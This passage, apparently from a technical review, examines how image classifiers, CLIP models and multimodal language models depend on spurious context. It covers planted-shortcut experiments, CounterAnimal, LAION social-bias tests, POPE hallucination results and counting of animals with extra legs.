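Photographs usually contain several clues that correlate with the label, and removing one may strengthen the others. Suppose, for the linear classifier in the earlier bird example, the bird is a feature of size 1, and the background and a boat are features of size 2. All three agree with the label in every training image. The smallest weights that fit are 0.11 for the bird, 0.22 for the background and 0.22 for the boat.

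Adding enough images with the wrong background makes the background useless as a clue, while the boat remains a perfect guide. The weights become 0.20 for the bird, 0 for the background and 0.40 for the boat. For a waterbird on water without a boat, the missing boat counts as evidence for a landbird. The first classifier gives this image a score of 0.11 + 0.44 − 0.44 = 0.11, which is correct. The second gives it 0.20 − (2 × 0.40) = −0.60, which is wrong, so correcting the background has introduced an error.

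Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a neural network's dependence on one spurious clue often increased its dependence on another. They tested this with UrbanCars, a set of images they built in which both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car. They also found that many image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs used watermarks, which few people would have thought to label, as a clue.

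Dharmasiri and colleagues confirmed that two shortcuts are harder to deal with than one. With a random 40% of the training images, worst-group accuracy was 44.8% with only the background as a shortcut, 52.0% with only the second object, and 16.8% with both. Making the groups as equal as possible raised accuracy with both shortcuts to 50.4%, while choosing the most difficult images raised it only to 23.2%.

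One approach is to balance all the shortcuts together, so that the classifier can't switch to one left unbalanced. But the number of groups doubles with each two-valued context. Ten contexts and two labels make 2,048 groups, and the 4,795 images in Waterbirds would average about two per group. Li and colleagues proposed training a separate last layer for each kind of shortcut and combining these layers, and reported that this reduced reliance on several shortcuts without increasing reliance on others. The method still requires a list of the shortcuts to guard against.

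Methods without group labels might avoid the need for such a list, but there is little evidence so far. Fazla and Hashemi report 84.3% on the version of UrbanCars in which only the background is a shortcut. With two shortcuts, their first network would have to learn both for their method to find the images that contradict either one.

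## Whether larger datasets remove the dependence, 2021–2026

COCO had 82,783 training photographs when the giraffe caption appeared. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, an image-recognition network trained on 400 million pictures, nearly 5,000 times as many. If small datasets caused the giraffe problem, networks trained on that many pictures should depend much less on context. They make fewer mistakes on unusual pictures, but several experiments suggest that the number of pictures is not the main reason.

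### Three ways to add data

"More data" can mean more images from the same source, more kinds of surroundings for each object, or images from additional sources. These changes have very different effects on the invented giraffe collection, where a missing tree divided the odds of a giraffe by 35 (70% divided by 2%). The last row of the table below shows the effect of adding pictures from the park in the same example, where 30% of the pictures of each animal include a tree.

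| Change to the invented collection | Giraffe photographs | Without a tree | A missing tree divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 35 |
| Ten times as many from the same source | 10,000 | 200 | 35 |
| Same number, but half chosen to have no tree | 1,000 | 500 | 1.4 |
| As many again from the park | 2,000 | 720 | 1.9 |

If giraffes in a dataset usually appear with trees, adding ten times as many pictures from the same source leaves trees as good a clue as before, but the additional pictures of giraffes without trees may help a network learn what a giraffe's body looks like. A larger dataset can therefore reduce errors even though the context remains just as useful, as Xiao and colleagues found when they enlarged their training set.

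Adding another data source can also introduce a new spurious correlation. If the park pictures were mostly of giraffes, the park's appearance would itself help predict the label "giraffe".

### Breast scans with a planted clue

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks with and without a planted correlation in the data, using magnetic resonance scans of more than 900 breast cancer patients from one hospital. Each scan consists of about 250 slices, and the network had to tell slices with a tumour from slices without one. They left out the slices next to a tumour, where the correct label could be unclear.

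The clean training sets contained patients chosen at random. In the others, all the tumour slices came from patients with one property and all the tumour-free slices from patients with another. In one set, for example, the tumour slices came from scanners with a 1.5-tesla magnetic field and the tumour-free slices from 3-tesla scanners. In another, only one of the two kinds of slice was shown upside down. The same 150 patients, chosen at random beforehand, provided the test images for every network. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

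| Training set | Patients | Training images | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, small | 150 | 6,490 | 71% | 77% |
| Clean, medium | 400 | 19,252 | 75% | 77% |
| Clean, large | 600 | 29,196 | 76% | 82% |
| Planted: ethnicity | 200 | 4,974 | 85% | 72% |
| Planted: magnetic field strength | 400 | 9,562 | 99% | 52% |
| Planted: image orientation | 500 | 24,138 | 100% | 52% |

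The network trained on 24,138 images with a planted orientation did little better than guessing, while one trained on 6,490 clean images was right 77% of the time. Quadrupling the number of patients in the clean set added only five percentage points. A vision transformer, which has a different design, also scored just 52% after training with the planted orientation and 55% with the planted field strength.

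Won and colleagues repeated the field-strength and orientation experiments ten times with different patients. Each time, validation accuracy reached about 100% within a few passes through the data, while test accuracy stayed near 50%. The validation images contained the same planted link as the training images, so a developer who had only those images would have thought the classifier nearly perfect.

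Not every planted link reduced test accuracy this much. Accuracy was 71% with a link to menopause and 74% with a link to the type of surgery, perhaps because these properties affect the image less than field strength does. Field strength affects the whole image, although the researchers could not tell scans at the two strengths apart by eye.

The experiment did not vary the size of the planted sets. But every training image in them agreed with the clue, so a larger set built the same way would contain no counterexamples either. The experiment therefore clearly shows that size cannot remove a perfect link, but it does not test the more common case in which a few percent of the images contradict the clue.

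### More combinations with the same number of images

To separate variety from size, an experiment has to change one and hold the other constant. *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (2021) sets out such a design. It defines diversity as

diversity = combinations of object and condition in the training set / all possible combinations

Suppose that ten objects and ten orientations make 100 combinations, and that the training set has 10,000 images. At 20% diversity, the set has 500 images of each of 20 combinations. At 80%, it has 125 images of each of 80 combinations. The more diverse set includes all the combinations in the less diverse one, and the test uses only combinations that the network has never seen. Since the size of the training set does not change, any difference in test accuracy must come from its diversity.

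*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) reports that networks recognised objects from unfamiliar viewpoints more accurately when they were trained on more combinations of object and viewpoint. This could be because a set with more viewpoints is likely to include some that are close to the test viewpoints. To check, the researchers ran a control in which the least diverse set had the viewpoints closest to the test viewpoints, and each larger set added more distant ones. Accuracy still rose, although the training viewpoints became less similar to the test viewpoints on average.

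These experiments varied the angle of the object or the lighting, not the surroundings, so applying them to giraffes and trees assumes that varying the background would have the same effect. Some evidence suggests that a little variety in backgrounds may not be enough. Beery and colleagues found that going from two camera locations to ten made little difference to accuracy at new locations.

Maximum variety may not be best. *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views* (2021) trained networks on 12 types of object from COCO, with 4,000 photographs of each, and varied the proportions of similar and diverse photographs. It then tested the networks on plain views of computer-modelled objects. A mixture of similar and diverse photographs gave better results than COCO's own distribution. This may be because a network needs repeated, similar views to learn an object's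 shape and varied views to learn what can change around it, but the experiment did not test this.

### How CLIP learns from captions

ImageNet needed people to check a label for each photograph, which limited its size. CLIP learns from pictures on the web and the text that accompanies them. It has one network that turns an image into a vector, or list of numbers, and another that turns text into a vector of the same length. The similarity of an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

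Training takes a batch of N pictures with their N captions and computes the similarity of every picture with every caption. If s_ij is the similarity of picture i and caption j, the probability that caption j belongs to picture i is

p(caption j | picture i) = e^(100 × s_ij) / [e^(100 × s_i1) + … + e^(100 × s_iN)]

The factor of 100 is typical of trained models. One term of the loss penalises a low probability for each picture's correct caption, and another does the same for each caption's correct picture. Training therefore brings matching pictures and captions closer together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

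To classify a photograph, a developer writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a giraffe" and "a photo of a zebra", and picks the caption most similar to the photograph. If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.27, the odds are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, in favour of the giraffe. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training pictures for the task.

This objective does not require the network to use the animal's features. If a batch contains one picture of a giraffe by a tree along with pictures of shoes, kitchens and cars, the network can match the giraffe picture to its caption using the tree alone.

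CLIP, released in 2021, did much better on altered test sets than earlier networks, a kind of gain that years of work on training methods had not produced. ImageNetV2 is a second set of test photographs, collected by a procedure similar to ImageNet's. Most networks trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it, and CLIP lost about 6. CLIP also lost less on sketches, on paintings and other renditions, and on photographs of household objects taken at unusual angles against random backgrounds.

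### What made CLIP more robust

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their source, the use of language in training, the use of written prompts in testing, and the loss function.

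They had to allow for the fact that a network that is better on ImageNet is usually better on altered tests too. They therefore measured effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the altered test − accuracy expected from an ImageNet-trained network that does equally well on ImageNet

To test the role of language, researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained some networks on the photographs with this text, using CLIP's method, and others on the same photographs with ordinary labels. The networks trained with text were no more robust than one would expect from their accuracy. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

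In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs from the YFCC collection. They first trained a network on the images alone, then trained it further with ImageNet labels for the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the altered tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on all the captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, though its training made hardly any use of language.

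Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the source of its training images, which they described as more diverse. More than a hundred variations of the prompts did not explain the robustness, and networks trained on ImageNet with similar loss functions gained little or none. Earlier studies of dataset size had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

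A network trained on more images from the same source makes fewer mistakes on altered tests because its accuracy rises on both ordinary and altered tests, but the relation between the two accuracies stays the same. The experiments did not vary diversity directly. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC, and these datasets may differ in many respects besides the variety of surroundings.

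How developers build a classifier also affects how much it depends on spurious context. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) tested 89 models on photographs with and without the usual spurious cues of each class. When the researchers kept CLIP's image network fixed and fitted a new last layer to ImageNet, effective robustness fell significantly. The image network was still the one trained on 400 million pictures, so the loss must have come from the new layer. This complements Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that training the last layer on balanced data can improve robustness.

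*Quality Not Quantity* (2022) trained CLIP models on data combined from several sources. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that the resulting robustness lay between the levels that each source gave separately. Adding a poor source to a good one can therefore reduce robustness, even though the combined set is larger and more varied.

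### Near-copies of the test images

A very large web collection may contain the test images or very similar ones, so sketches that are out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet may not be for one trained on the web. In LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in a standard test set of sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They also found that a CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches least similar to its training data and up to 69% of those with a near-copy in that data.

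These figures suggest that familiarity explains much of CLIP's success, but unfamiliar sketches may simply be harder. The researchers therefore removed the similar pictures and trained new models:

1. Start with about 200 million LAION images, from which duplicates have already gone, and add the ImageNet training images.
2. For each test sketch, find the most similar image in ImageNet.
3. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that one.
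4. Train CLIP from the beginning on what is left.

Removing 8.3 million training images similar to the test sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same ordinary accuracy would score only about 14%, so the similar images explain a small part of CLIP's advantage. On ObjectNet, which shows objects against random backgrounds and from unusual angles, removing similar images lowered accuracy only from 44.0% to 43.7%.

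The remaining collection still had many sketches, including sketches of other animals, so the experiment does not show how CLIP would do on a kind of picture entirely absent from its training data. It also does not show whether the remaining advantage comes from the number of images or their variety, because the LAION set exceeded ImageNet in both.

In the same work, the researchers selected 100 million LAION images by discarding those least similar to the images in six test sets. A model trained on this selection roughly matched one trained on the 200 million, so half of the larger set added almost nothing to performance on those tests. But the selection relied on the test images, so a developer who did not know what pictures to expect could not repeat it.

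### Polar bears on grass

Most of the tests on which CLIP did well came from research on the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that CLIP might have picked up different shortcuts from its own training data. They built a test called CounterAnimal to look for them:

1. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each of many animals from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife sightings.
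2. They removed poor photographs by hand, including those in which the animal was small or mostly hidden.
3. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, with categories such as snow, grass, water and sky.
4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

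The resulting test set contained 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees. The photographs were recent, so few are likely to have been in LAION-400M, and near-copies probably affect this test less than the older tests.

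The table shows average results for two sizes of CLIP model, neither of which Wang and colleagues used to choose the photographs. DataComp and DFN are collections of web data filtered strictly for quality. The numbers in their names are approximate counts of image-text pairs, in billions.

| Training data | Smaller model: easy | Smaller model: hard | Drop | Larger model: easy | Larger model: hard | Drop |
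|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| OpenAI's 400 million | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |

Training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, which has less than a fifth as many pairs, reduced the drop by only 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. Even these figures may overstate the benefit of the larger dataset, because the model used to choose the photographs was trained on LAION-400M. DataComp has about half as many pairs as LAION-2B, but training on it produced drops that were 3.9 and 6.6 points smaller, respectively. The drop also depended on network size. Among models trained on LAION-2B, it fell from 20.0 points for the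 smaller model in the table to 10.6 for the largest model tested.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on images in which 80% of each class had one particular background colour, then changed the background colours in the test. Training with CLIP's own loss function did no better than ordinary training, even when the captions named the background colour as well as the object. The researchers proved that, in a simplified linear model, training aligns the background with the object's name if the background is prominent enough and almost always matches the caption.

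### What the smaller drops mean

A smaller drop in percentage points does not necessarily mean that a model uses the background less. The odds of a correct answer give a clearer comparison. For the smaller model trained on LAION-400M, the odds fell from 2.7:1 on the easy photographs to 1.1:1 on the hard ones, a factor of about 2.5. For the larger model trained on DataComp, they fell from 8.3:1 to 4.0:1, a factor of 2.1. The factor is between 2.1 and 2.5 in all ten cases in the table.

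On this measure, better data and larger networks improved recognition against every background, but the handicap from an uncommon background hardly changed. This would fit the earlier calculation, in which strong evidence from the body outweighs a fixed penalty for a missing tree. However, the factor only summarises averages over 45 animals, and Wang and colleagues based their own conclusions on two other measures, the drop in points and effective robustness. The increase from 52% to 80% on hard photographs matters most to someone who needs to recognise animals in the field.

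Some of the drop may be due to chance rather than the background. With about 160 easy and 130 hard photographs per animal, a model with a true accuracy of 70% on both would still have measured accuracies more than five points apart about a third of the time. The average drop of 30 points for the model used to choose the groups is too large for chance to be the main explanation. Another possible cause is that animals look different in different places. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree is usually perched.

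*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot be the only cause of the gaps. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) likewise points out that a fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean a model relies on the background, and that high accuracy does not prove it uses the object.

Wang and colleagues claim that networks trained on ImageNet were more robust than CLIP on this test, with drops of 7.7 to 20.3 points. The difference is smaller between networks with similar accuracy on the easy photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 81.4% on them and lost 15.4 points, while the larger CLIP model trained on LAION-2B scored 82.2% and lost 16.0. Some ImageNet-trained networks have a clearer advantage, but this would be expected because the photographs were selected using a CLIP model. A test built around the errors of an ImageNet network might well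 favour CLIP, so the result mainly shows that robustness depends on which shortcuts a test contains.

Different networks also tend to do worse on the same classes when the usual cues are missing. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, the drop in performance for each class had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Either the models learned similar links because photographers everywhere have similar habits, or photographs without the usual cues are harder for any model.

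CLIP's dependence on backgrounds also appears in tests that keep the object the same. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's model on Waterbirds without training it on that dataset. The model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. Another model, trained on 12 million image-text pairs, was less sensitive to the background than CLIP, which was trained on 400 million, but the two models also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) found that CLIP, choosing between "spider" and "crab", correctly labelled only about 42% of spiders on a beach, which is worse than guessing.

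### Social bias in LAION-400M and LAION-2B

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared social bias in LAION-400M and the English part of LAION's larger collection, which has 2.32 billion pairs. A hate-speech detector flagged 0.298% of randomly sampled captions from the smaller collection and 0.344% from the larger one, an increase of about 15%. The paper reports a more cautious figure of 12%, which compares the top of the margin of error for the smaller collection with the bottom of the margin for the larger one.

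They also tested CLIP models of the same design trained on the two collections. The test images were standardised portraits of 597 people, all in the same grey T-shirt on a white background. The models had to choose among eight labels: "human being", four words for animals, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

| Result | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 73.9% | 75.4% |
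| People labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black women labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Black men labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |

The model trained on more data did slightly better on ImageNet but much worse on this test, so a developer who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would have missed the decline.

The comparison does not isolate size, because the LAION team also lowered the minimum similarity score for including a pair, from 0.30 in the smaller collection to 0.28 in the larger one. The large swing for Black men may also exaggerate the change inside the model. A difference of 0.01 in similarity multiplies the odds of one label over another by 2.7, and the portraits are so alike that a small shift could change the top label for many of them at once.

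*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 models. For some of the large models, the bigger dataset raised the probability of labelling Black men "criminal" by 65% and Latino men by 69%, according to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025). The 2025 paper also summarises another comparison, in which the larger dataset doubled a measure of gender skew and significantly increased racial skew.

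In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the impressions people form from faces. They found that the larger a CLIP model's training set, the more closely the structure of its biases resembled that of human biases. One would expect this from collection bias, since a larger sample reveals weaker regularities in the source.

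None of these tests concerns an object's surroundings, as the plain portraits show. But they are relevant to the claim about dataset size because the links they measure also come from the source of the data.

### Image networks in 2025 and 2026

*From What to How* (2025) searched CLIP models for parts of the network that contributed unexpectedly to confident answers and found more than 220 failures, some due to spurious visual cues. It also measured how often a model scored a true image of a class above a distractor, such as a picture of the usual surroundings without the object. Larger CLIP models did better at this, as they had on CounterAnimal, and CLIP was more robust to such distractors than linear classifiers. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane" for both a bird and a machine, and with images that contained misleading text.

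*Concept Regions Matter* compares 18 CLIP variants using controlled versions of the same images, which avoids some of the problems with CounterAnimal. In one example, CLIP identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water around it.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) removes background cues from a large CLIP model without training images. The method splits the weights of the last four layers into 4,096 directions and lists the concepts that each direction represents most strongly. A language model, GPT-5-mini, rates each list from 1 to 5 on how closely it relates to backgrounds or locations, and the method deletes every direction rated 3 or higher. This made the model more robust on Waterbirds, so at least some of its dependence on context came from directions that could be removed after training.

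*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* adapts CounterAnimal's natural photographs into a harder test for networks pretrained on images and text. It pairs similar-looking animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and shows each against only one background while the network learns to tell them apart. The test then includes photographs of each animal against the other's background. To pass, a network must rely on what it learned about animals and backgrounds during pretraining.

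## Multimodal models and unfamiliar scenes, 2023–2026

A multimodal model takes an image and a question or request in ordinary language, and replies in ordinary language. It can write a caption, as the programs of 2015 did, or answer a question such as "Is there a tree in the image?" Developers train these models on far more pictures and text than COCO contains, yet the models still sometimes report objects that are common in a type of scene but missing from the image.

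### How an image reaches the language model

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design of these models. An image encoder, often from a CLIP-type network, turns the photograph into lists of numbers. An alignment network converts these into a form the language model can process along with the words of the question. The language model then writes the answer one word at a time.

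Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately, then train the combined model to write captions. Finally, they fine-tune it on instruction data, which pairs images with questions or requests and suitable answers.

A multimodal model can acquire a link between giraffes and trees at several points. The image encoder may produce similar numbers for a savanna with a tree and one without. The language model may have learned from text that giraffes feed on trees, and the instruction data may contain many answers that mention both.

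Li and colleagues suspected that the instruction data led models to name objects absent from an image. They asked several models for short captions of COCO photographs and scored them with CHAIR, which measures how often captions name absent objects. LLaVA named an absent object in 32.7% of its captions, compared with 13.0% for OSCAR, an older and smaller model, and 3.7% for InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP's instruction data came from public datasets with fairly short answers, whereas most of the other models learned from longer answers that text-only language models had written.

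Caption length explains part of this difference. LLaVA's captions averaged 64 words and InstructBLIP's fewer than nine, so LLaVA had many more chances to make a mistake. But a larger share of the objects LLaVA mentioned were also absent from the image, 10.5% compared with 2.6% for InstructBLIP.

For four of the models, between 56% and 66% of the objects hallucinated in photographs with a dining table were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables in COCO. This could be an effect of co-occurrence or just of frequency, since the objects found around tables are also common elsewhere.

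### Asking about objects that are not there

Li and colleagues designed a test called POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) that helps to separate frequency from co-occurrence. It uses 500 COCO photographs and asks six questions about each, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three questions concern objects that are present and three concern absent ones. The test has three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

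- The random version picks any absent objects.
- The popular version picks the absent objects that are most common in the whole dataset.
- The adversarial version picks the absent objects that most often co-occur with the objects in the photograph. For a desk with a laptop and a keyboard, it might ask about a mouse.

| Accuracy in 2023 | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.7% | 81.4% | 74.4% |
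| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| LLaVA | 54.4% | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3% | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

A model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. The bottom three models answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions, so their scores provide little evidence about co-occurrence.

In all three versions, InstructBLIP recognised 93% to 94% of the objects that were present, so nearly all of its 14-point drop in accuracy came from the absent ones. Because accuracy is the average of the results on present and absent objects, the table implies that InstructBLIP wrongly answered "yes" for 16% of random absent objects, 31% of popular ones and 45% of co-occurring ones. About half of the increase came with frequency alone. For MiniGPT-4, the figures are 27%, 46% and 50%, so co-occurrence added little beyond frequency.

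Some of these "yes" answers may have been correct. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from a similar test because they often appear unlabelled in COCO photographs. The adversarial version of POPE is especially likely to include questions about such objects, since an unlabelled keyboard is usually near a labelled computer.

POPE remains in use. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with 27,000 questions on three photograph collections. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) calls the adversarial questions the hardest and attributes their difficulty to language priors. A low score alone cannot establish that language priors are the cause, because an encoder that cannot distinguish a desk with a computer mouse from one without would produce the same errors.

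### Automatic searches for misleading cues

POPE draws its questions from labelled objects, so on COCO it cannot test whether a road makes a model report a car. Hosseini and colleagues built a program that searches more widely:

1. GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear in photographs of an object. Further questions to GPT-4 remove unsuitable suggestions, such as parts of the object itself.
2. An object detector scores every photograph for each remaining cue.
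3. For each cue, the program takes the 100 COCO photographs with the highest scores and the 100 with the lowest. It asks the multimodal model, in three different wordings, whether the object is present.
4. The program reports the cue that makes the largest difference to the share of "yes" answers.

They ran the search once on photographs with the object and once on photographs without it. The table gives averages over COCO's object types.

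| Model | Object present, with cue: "yes" | Object present, without cue: "yes" | Object absent, with cue: "yes" | Object absent, without cue: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The differences in recognition are probably overestimated, because the program keeps only the strongest cue for each object. If a model recognised an object 90% of the time whatever the surroundings, its recognition rates on two sets of 100 photographs would still typically differ by about 4 percentage points, and the largest of 20 independent differences would be about 8. However, Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and found evidence of real effects. Chance matters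 less for absent objects, where the rates without the cue are close to zero.

The photographs may also differ in how clearly they show the object. GPT-4o-mini's largest difference was for keyboards, which it recognised 67 points more often when there was a wrist rest. A photograph with a wrist rest was probably taken close to the keyboard, while one without may show the keyboard from across a room.

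Giraffes were again among the easiest objects. The strongest cues, which included fences and savanna, changed recognition by only 0.7 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. In photographs without giraffes, the strongest cue raised false reports of them by at most 2 points. If trees were among the cues GPT-4 suggested, their effect was no larger. These results agree with the earlier erasing tests, in which giraffe classifiers were accurate and robust.

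At the other extreme, LLaVA reported a potted plant 83 percentage points more often in photographs with a vase than in those without one. The question may partly explain that figure, since a vase with a plant in it could reasonably count as a potted plant.

### The giraffe without spots

A giraffe was born without spots at Brights Zoo in Tennessee on July 31, 2023. The previous one was probably born in Tokyo in 1972, so the models available in 2023 had probably never been trained on a picture of one. The blog AI Weirdness tried photographs of the animal on two models that had public demonstrations, and called the experiment "entirely unscientific." This evidence is anecdotal and old by the standards of the field.

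One of the models, MMICL, described a giraffe standing next to a fence in a zoo enclosure. It gave the same answer when asked what was unusual about the animal and when asked to name something not in the image. InstructBLIP, the best model on POPE that year, gave a fluent description that included two chairs, a person in a grey shirt and a pink umbrella, all apparently invented.

When asked whether anything was unusual about the giraffe's coat, InstructBLIP once answered that the giraffe was brown and that this was a rare colour. In further trials it described the coat as spotted, striped, or brown and white, and once answered that the giraffe was wearing a coat. It answered "striped" when the question offered "striped, spotted, or plain", but "spotted" when that option came first.

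The most useful comparison in the experiment was with an ordinary, spotted baby giraffe. InstructBLIP gave the same range of answers for it, including "striped", so the missing spots cannot be the only reason for the model's errors. Its answers seem to have depended more on the wording of the question than on the giraffe's coat.

### Animals with extra legs

Researchers have since tested the same problem with many more pictures, usually by changing a familiar thing and asking the model to count. When a model is asked how many legs a dog has, the rest of the dog and its surroundings are the context, which suggests the answer "four".

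In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to 91 kinds of animal, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They checked the pictures by hand and asked the models, "How many legs does this animal have?" They also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other game boards, and tested the models on optical illusions and patterned grids.

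Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. When asked to count the legs of animals pictured with an extra one, they were right 2.1% of the time on average. People could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds. Across all seven kinds of altered picture, the models averaged 17.0% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers would have been correct for the ordinary version of the picture.

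In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built a broader test with 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair has a normal image and a version with an unusual number of some part, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. They tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions with four options.

The models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, compared with 98.9% and 97.5% for people. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number of parts. They gave that number in 64% to 67% of answers when a part was missing and 22% to 36% when there were extra parts.

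Some of the errors were probably ordinary miscounting. Accuracy on the altered images was 69% when the correct answer was two, but 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on the normal images did not decline in this way, because a model that has learned the usual number can give it without counting.

### Missing detail, the language prior and the question

A multimodal model can miss an animal's fifth leg even when its image encoder's output contains enough information to detect it. Vo and colleagues found this in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. They trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output for 5,598 pictures of mammals to distinguish those with four legs from those with five. On new pictures, the classifier was right 95.3% of the time. The complete model was right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

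A classifier trained on the language model's last layer still reached 89.1%, so the distinction was still present near the end of the network but did not determine the answer. Vo and colleagues concluded that the language model overrides what the encoder detects, but two things weaken this conclusion. An editing program produced the five-legged animals, and traces of the editing might have helped the classifier. The complete model was also poor at telling four plain rectangles from five (65.5%), which suggests that it could not count well even when no familiar animal could bias its answer.

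Hosseini and colleagues have evidence that the encoder contributes too. They trained linear classifiers on an encoder's output to recognise 15 kinds of object, without a language model. Accuracy was about 6 points lower on photographs without the usual cues, a drop similar to that of the complete Qwen2-VL model. But the classifiers were trained on photographs that contained those cues, so some of the dependence may have come from the classifiers rather than the encoder.

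In another experiment, they deleted the area showing the object from COCO images before the images reached the encoder. LLaVA still reported the object in 40.0% of the images with a misleading cue and 16.4% of those without. It never did so on a completely black image, so its false reports required something in the picture, although the shape of the deleted area may have been a clue. Qwen2-VL reported objects in 5.5% of black images and Llama 3.2 in 4.0%. Those answers must have come from the question and the models' own tendencies, since a black image contains no cues.

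The two altered-object studies differ on how much the animal's name matters. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names in the questions with general words, such as "animal" for "parrot", and accuracy hardly changed. Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name on the pictures, and average accuracy fell from 17.0% to 12.6%. These results are compatible if the model can usually identify the subject from the image alone. They do not rule out a language prior, because the language model can supply the usual number once the encoder's output identifies a parrot.

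Alzahrani and colleagues also tried several ways of making models rely more on the picture:

| Change | Effect on accuracy with altered images | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | +4.3 points | 16 |
| Warn that counts may be unrealistic | +4.3 points | 16 |
| Let the model reason before answering | +3.8 points | 4 |
| Increase the weight of the relevant image regions inside the model | +3.3 points | 14 |

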